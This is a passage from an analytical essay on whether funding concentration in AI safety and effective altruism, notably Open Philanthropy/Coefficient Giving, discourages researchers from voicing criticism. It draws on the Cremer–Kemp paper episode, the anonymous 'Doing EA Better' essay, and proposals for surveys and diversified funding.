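She also wrote that they did not know whether the warnings were justified. In the discussion that followed, she said that the senior scholars had given no convincing evidence and that her experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. She was more worried that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs believed the funder would retaliate and acted on that belief.

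Several funders replied in public. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, said he was sorry about what the authors had gone through and offered to find money for in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. One grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against the authors or their institutions. Another wrote that whoever had given the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds said it was interested in funding critiques. These replies are weak evidence about past decisions, because a funder that punished critics would be unlikely to admit it, but they make retaliation more embarrassing because the authors could quote them.

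Other readers doubted parts of the account. One asked what the attempts to prevent publication had involved and whether anyone had made a real threat. Cremer named nobody, to protect people's privacy, so outsiders can't check the account. A commenter who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy found it inconceivable that the funder would drop the Oxford institute, with its dozens of researchers, over one paper. The commenter also found no grants to the Cambridge centre in Open Philanthropy's database, and argued that the funder therefore had no money there to cut. That is a good answer to fears of losing an existing grant, but someone at Cambridge could still have worried about a future application.

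Some critics complained that the paper covered too many subjects and skipped obvious counterarguments, which would have been an honest reason to advise against publishing it. Cremer replied that reviewers demanded much more proof from her and Kemp than from authors with orthodox views. Nobody has compared how the same reviewers treated similar papers, so it's hard to say who was right.

Émile Torres, a fierce critic of longtermism, later revealed that they had co-written an earlier version. A forum user said that failing to disclose this was deceptive and asked whether it explained the hostility. Cremer (posting as CarlaZoeC) replied that she had joined an early draft by Torres and Kemp in December 2020. She said the collaboration ended because she and Kemp wanted a very different tone and content, and also because of Torres's reputation among effective altruists. According to her, the people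 whose reactions she described had read a completely different paper and didn't know about the earlier draft. If so, dislike of Torres can't explain how they reacted.

### What funding the authors had

Both authors had links to AI safety funding before the paper appeared. CERN's short biography *Cremer, Carla Zoe* says she was due to begin a doctorate in autumn 2021 on a scholarship from the Future of Humanity Institute, and had earlier received a grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records $939,263 for doctoral places at the institute in February 2020. This money probably helped pay for her place, though the entry names no students. The scholarship came before the paper, so it does not show that anyone chose to support her after reading the criticism.

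*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) discussed catastrophic climate change in August 2022, when Kemp was still at the Cambridge centre. One of his co-authors worked at Cremer's institute in Oxford. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, kept funding the Cambridge centre afterwards. It gave the centre $1 million, and its support helped pay for a new director from July 2023 (Future of Life Institute, *University of Cambridge*).

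There is no public evidence that either author lost a grant or a post because of the paper. Grant records would not show the other losses Cremer described, such as a mentor who stops helping, nor would they show any application she and Kemp decided not to make.

After publication, she wrote that effective altruists had "so far been kind towards me", but she later complained of neglect. She had brought MacAskill proposals for reforming the movement, including spreading funding decisions among more people, and had offered to advise on experiments. She says he passed the proposals to his team and nobody contacted her again. The Future Fund's parent organisation had let many outsiders choose grants before it collapsed. She welcomed that, though she thought the organisation had not measured the results.

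Cremer returned to the subject in a 2023 essay for Vox. *How effective altruists ignored risk* quotes people who contacted her because they didn't feel able to voice their doubts openly, one of whom called the movement "a weird ideological cartel". Because these people sought out a well-known critic, their messages show that some members were afraid, but not how many.

### The anonymous authors of *Doing EA Better*

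In January 2023 about ten people published *Doing EA Better*, an essay of more than 20,000 words on what was wrong with effective altruism. Most of them worked on existential risk. They stayed anonymous because they thought signing it would endanger their careers, their access to the movement's events and offices, and their chances of ever getting funded again. Most had insecure jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding.

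The essay's main distinction is between "shallow" and "deep" criticism. A shallow critic might say, in the movement's own vocabulary, that a charity's rating should be 12% higher. A deep critic suggests that a basic method or a prominent person is wrong, and may sound like an outsider. The authors thought effective altruists loved shallow criticism but resisted deep criticism.

They cited a 2022 contest for criticism of the movement, in which one entrant warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed a few months later. The entrant used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career and won nothing. Readers heavily downvoted a comment that gave further reasons for caution, and its author deleted it. The episode illustrates why a movement might want people to be able to give such warnings under their own names, though losing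 a contest doesn't prove suppression.

The authors believed funders who said they welcomed disagreement, but found it hard to rely on that promise. They saw few deep critiques among funded projects, thought grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions, and had heard grantmakers dismiss scientific work because the scientists were not "value-aligned" enough. They took this to mean loyalty to a whole package of views, including longtermism and utilitarian ethics. They also cited the treatment of Cremer and Kemp, so the two complaints are not fully independent.

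The essay criticizes the movement's hierarchy, lack of diversity, neglect of whole academic disciplines and closeness to donors. Low AI risk is not one of its themes, and someone could accept all of these criticisms and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%. The essay is relevant here because researchers who doubt AI catastrophe also challenge a basic assumption of the movement, and might expect the same reception as these critics.

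When a reader asked for examples of work that fear had suppressed, the authors replied that there would be few, since people hadn't published it. They offered their own essay as an example and pointed to commenters who had kept quiet to protect their funding. The reply is logical, but critics who were wrong could give the same one. In *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, another forum user described their own use of an anonymous account in early 2021, after they became unhappy with the community.

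ConcernedEAs, the group's shared forum account, later said that its members would probably remain anonymous until "costly signals" showed that deep criticism was safe. A costly signal is something a funder would be unlikely to do unless it meant it. A five-year grant to a known critic would be a stronger signal than a welcoming comment, because the funder would be spending money and perhaps risking embarrassment. Open Philanthropy's essay contest, announced two months after the group's essay, was a modest signal by this standard because the prizes were small.

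### How people can fall silent without any refusals

A researcher can reasonably fear a funder even if the funder is entirely fair. Suppose a researcher lives on a grant of $100,000 a year and thinks there is a 5% chance that publishing a critical paper would lose them the next grant. If no one else would fund the work, the expected loss is $5,000. If there is an 80% chance that another funder would replace the grant, the expected loss falls to $1,000. Most of the benefit of good criticism goes to other people in the field, so even a small expected loss may stop the researcher from publishing.

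Directors have more at stake. At the same 5% risk, a director whose institute gets $2 million a year from one funder would expect to lose $100,000 if a colleague's paper caused offence. The director might discourage the paper even if they agreed with it. A junior researcher who would have taken the risk alone may then give way to a supervisor.

Short grants make this worse. If a researcher thinks each yearly renewal carries a 5% risk of losing the money, the risk over five renewals is about 23%. With a five-year grant, they could publish dissenting work in the first year and have four more years to find another funder.

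Because funders make decisions privately, researchers continue to fear that criticising them will hurt their chances of funding. Suppose a funder rejects 80% of all proposals, regardless of whether the applicants have criticised it. If ten critics apply, about eight will be rejected, and most won't learn why. Their colleagues will hear about these rejections, and the funder can't easily prove that criticism wasn't the reason. This discourages others from criticising the funder, so few people learn from experience that it is safe to do so.

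Because the field is close-knit, a critic may risk a reference or a friendship as well as a grant. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers, funders and company staff who live, socialise and work together in a few places, mainly London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told the magazine that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger.

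The article is also a counterexample, since Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. It warned that the field's insularity could lead people to mistake groupthink for truth, and quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blaming grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders for too much enthusiasm about one kind of interpretability research. Its writer did not dispute that AI could be very dangerous, but did mention the funder, which a timid grantee could have avoided.

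The problem also occurs outside philanthropy. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity for fear of professional retaliation, told Transformer that communications, policy and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that people then avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. A doubter who leaves a nonprofit for an AI company may therefore find it easier to say that AI is safe but harder to criticise the employer.

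### What would reveal a chilling effect

No safety-aligned funder appears to have published an anonymous survey of whether grantees withhold criticism for fear of losing money. The risk surveys of 2020, 2021 and 2026 covered other topics. An outside body could run one cheaply, though a promise of anonymity might not reassure grantees in a field where a job title and a city can identify someone.

A list experiment would help estimate how many people withhold criticism of funders, because nobody has to admit it directly. Researchers show a random half of the respondents four harmless statements, such as "I have changed research topic in the past two years", and ask only how many are true of them. The other half see a fifth as well, "I have withheld criticism of a funder to protect my income." If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second's is 2.1, about 30% of people have probably withheld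 criticism for that reason, but no one can tell who they are.

This protection makes the result less precise. If people's totals typically differ from the average by about one, a survey with 200 people in each group would give a figure of 30%, plus or minus 20 percentage points. Recruiting 400 grantees would be difficult in a field this size, so the organisers might have to combine the method with ordinary anonymous questions.

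They should also ask what people had withheld. Someone might hide a low risk estimate, a very high one, a complaint about slow decisions or a dislike of a particular donor. Only the first would support the claim that funders silence doubters. Asking academics with permanent posts the same questions would help separate fear about funding from ordinary reluctance to offend colleagues.

Another approach is to compare what people publish before and after they stop depending on a safety funder. A sudden increase in criticism would suggest they had been holding back, but some people leave because they have changed their minds. The best cases would be grants that ended for reasons unrelated to the recipient's views, such as Good Ventures' withdrawal from a whole area in 2024.

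### The complaint from the other side

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff gave the highest risk estimates in the 2021 survey. He says that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. In 2025 he contrasted this message with a milder one common in effective altruism, that the outcome is hard to predict but the chance of disaster is worryingly high. He suggested that people chose the milder message largely because it was more acceptable in polite company. If he is right, social pressure makes safety researchers sound less worried than they are, which is the opposite of what doubters fear.

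Luke Muehlhauser, whose own reasoning leads him to think disaster is probable, replied in a personal capacity. He said he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technologies in circumstances nobody can yet foresee. He wanted people who shared Yudkowsky's belief to argue for it "loudly and repeatedly", because he thought lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

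He also thought that public argument was only a small part of the work, and that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people who spent years, mostly behind the scenes, on things such as government AI safety institutes, company safety policies and export controls on chips. A grantmaker with that opinion may encourage the pessimists' campaign and still put most of the money elsewhere. His reply is good evidence that a senior grantmaker could talk openly about probable doom, but he was in a much safer position than someone waiting for a grant.

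MIRI's history does not suggest that pessimism alone disqualified a group from funding. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, then $3.75 million over three years in 2017 and about $7.7 million over two years in 2020. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, which let it continue without the approval of any one foundation. MIRI concentrated on technical research when it received Open Philanthropy's grants. It now tries to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence, and the earlier grants are weak evidence of how Coefficient would judge that campaign.

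PauseAI, which began in 2023 and campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, has relied heavily on volunteers and individual donors. Open Philanthropy funded interpretability research by Nora Belrose, who had argued publicly against a pause, and PauseAI's supporters might resent that. But Muehlhauser had said that his colleagues put relatively little money into campaigns for particular remedies. A funder can share PauseAI's fears and still think a halt is unattainable or that protests won't bring it about.

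Theorists have a related complaint. One writer on LessWrong argued that Open Philanthropy was relying on AI systems to help solve alignment, using methods that would fail once those systems became much more capable than people. Experiments on current models suit academics and grantmakers because they produce quick results that are fairly easy to assess. The writer thought better theory was needed before asking an AI to solve the deeper problem, and that Open Philanthropy was spending too little on that theory. Promising researchers then took jobs they considered useless because those were the jobs available, and the writer had recently met two who had more or less burnt out.

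Two people are a tiny sample, and researchers in any field tend to think their own approach is underfunded. Still, the complaint describes a way for a funder to discourage dissent without disliking anyone's opinions. If grantmakers find experiments easier to judge than proofs, and the most pessimistic researchers mostly propose proofs, pessimists will struggle to get grants. The same preference for testable projects may have helped doubters such as Arvind Narayanan.

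### Whether both complaints can be true

Doubters and extreme pessimists could both be right about their own treatment. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals from each of three groups.

| Applicants' view of the risk | Proposals | Funded |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100 | 10 |
| Middling | 100 | 30 |
| Near certain | 100 | 10 |

The doubters succeed 10% of the time, while everyone else succeeds 40 times in 200, or 20%. The pessimists can make the same calculation. Comparing only the average risk estimates of successful and unsuccessful applicants could hide this pattern, because the losses at the two ends would partly cancel out. An analyst would need to compare success rates across the whole range of risk estimates.

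A fair funder could also end up with the results in this table. People who think the danger is negligible have little reason to propose ways of reducing it, and people who think catastrophe is nearly certain may consider most fundable research hopeless. People with views in between are the most likely to believe that another monitoring tool or training programme will make a difference.

The known cases fit somewhat better with funders preferring certain kinds of work than with funders preferring moderate beliefs. Open Philanthropy supported both Belrose, who thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely, and MIRI, which thinks it is likely, when both were doing technical research. Campaigners, combative critics of donors and people whose results are hard to assess seem more likely to struggle, however likely they think catastrophe is. But the cases are few, and people who get large grants are not typical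 applicants.

Complaints from both doubters and pessimists don't prove that the funder is balanced. It might treat one group unfairly and have good reasons for refusing the other, or it might be fair to both and refuse most people. One group's complaint also doesn't rebut the other's, since a doubter who is afraid to speak is no better off if a pessimist is afraid too.

### Ways to depend less on one funder

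Cremer wanted to break up the big funding bodies, make their decisions more open, and reduce each organisation's reliance on the movement's money. A forum user asked who could break up a private foundation, since it belongs to its donors. Others in the discussion doubted that more funders would solve everything. If the funders all think alike, an applicant is barely better off than with one, and if they differ too much, some will pay for projects that others consider harmful. Still, if several funders who don't defer to one another all refused an applicant, their refusals would be more informative, because one person's grudge couldn't explain them all.

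Coefficient Giving accepted part of this argument in October 2025, when it described its share of the field's money as concentrated and said that others could correct its blind spots. It wrote that it had been slow to act on its own view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and that it was now catching up. It was glad that a smaller funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of that work independently. However, Coefficient Giving was admitting that it had done too little about AI risk, and it did not mention overlooking evidence that the risk was smaller than its staff believed.

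Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source, according to the same statement. This can create an unofficial match for outside donations. If a group caps Good Ventures' share at half its budget, each extra dollar from elsewhere lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. With a 40% cap, each outside dollar lets it accept about 67 cents more.

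Such a limit gives a group some protection. An organisation that loses 40% of its income can cut staff and survive, whereas one that loses 90% will probably close. But the limit also holds back groups with few other donors, including unpopular ones at either end of the debate, because they can't raise the outside money that would let them accept more from their main funder.

Policy groups also have reason to seek other donors because politicians notice who funds them. Coefficient's staff wrote that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy from European ones. For this reason, the staff usually advise donors separately instead of pooling their money, which at least leaves each donor free to decline the advice.

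Research groups have diversified their funding in different ways. Epoch AI has paying clients, though nearly all its listed donations in 2026 still came from Coefficient. MIRI's 2025 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund was mostly matching money, so MIRI had to raise money from other donors before it could collect the full amount. The Cambridge centre used the Future of Life Institute's support to guarantee its director's post for five years, so the director could publish unwelcome work without losing their salary during that time.
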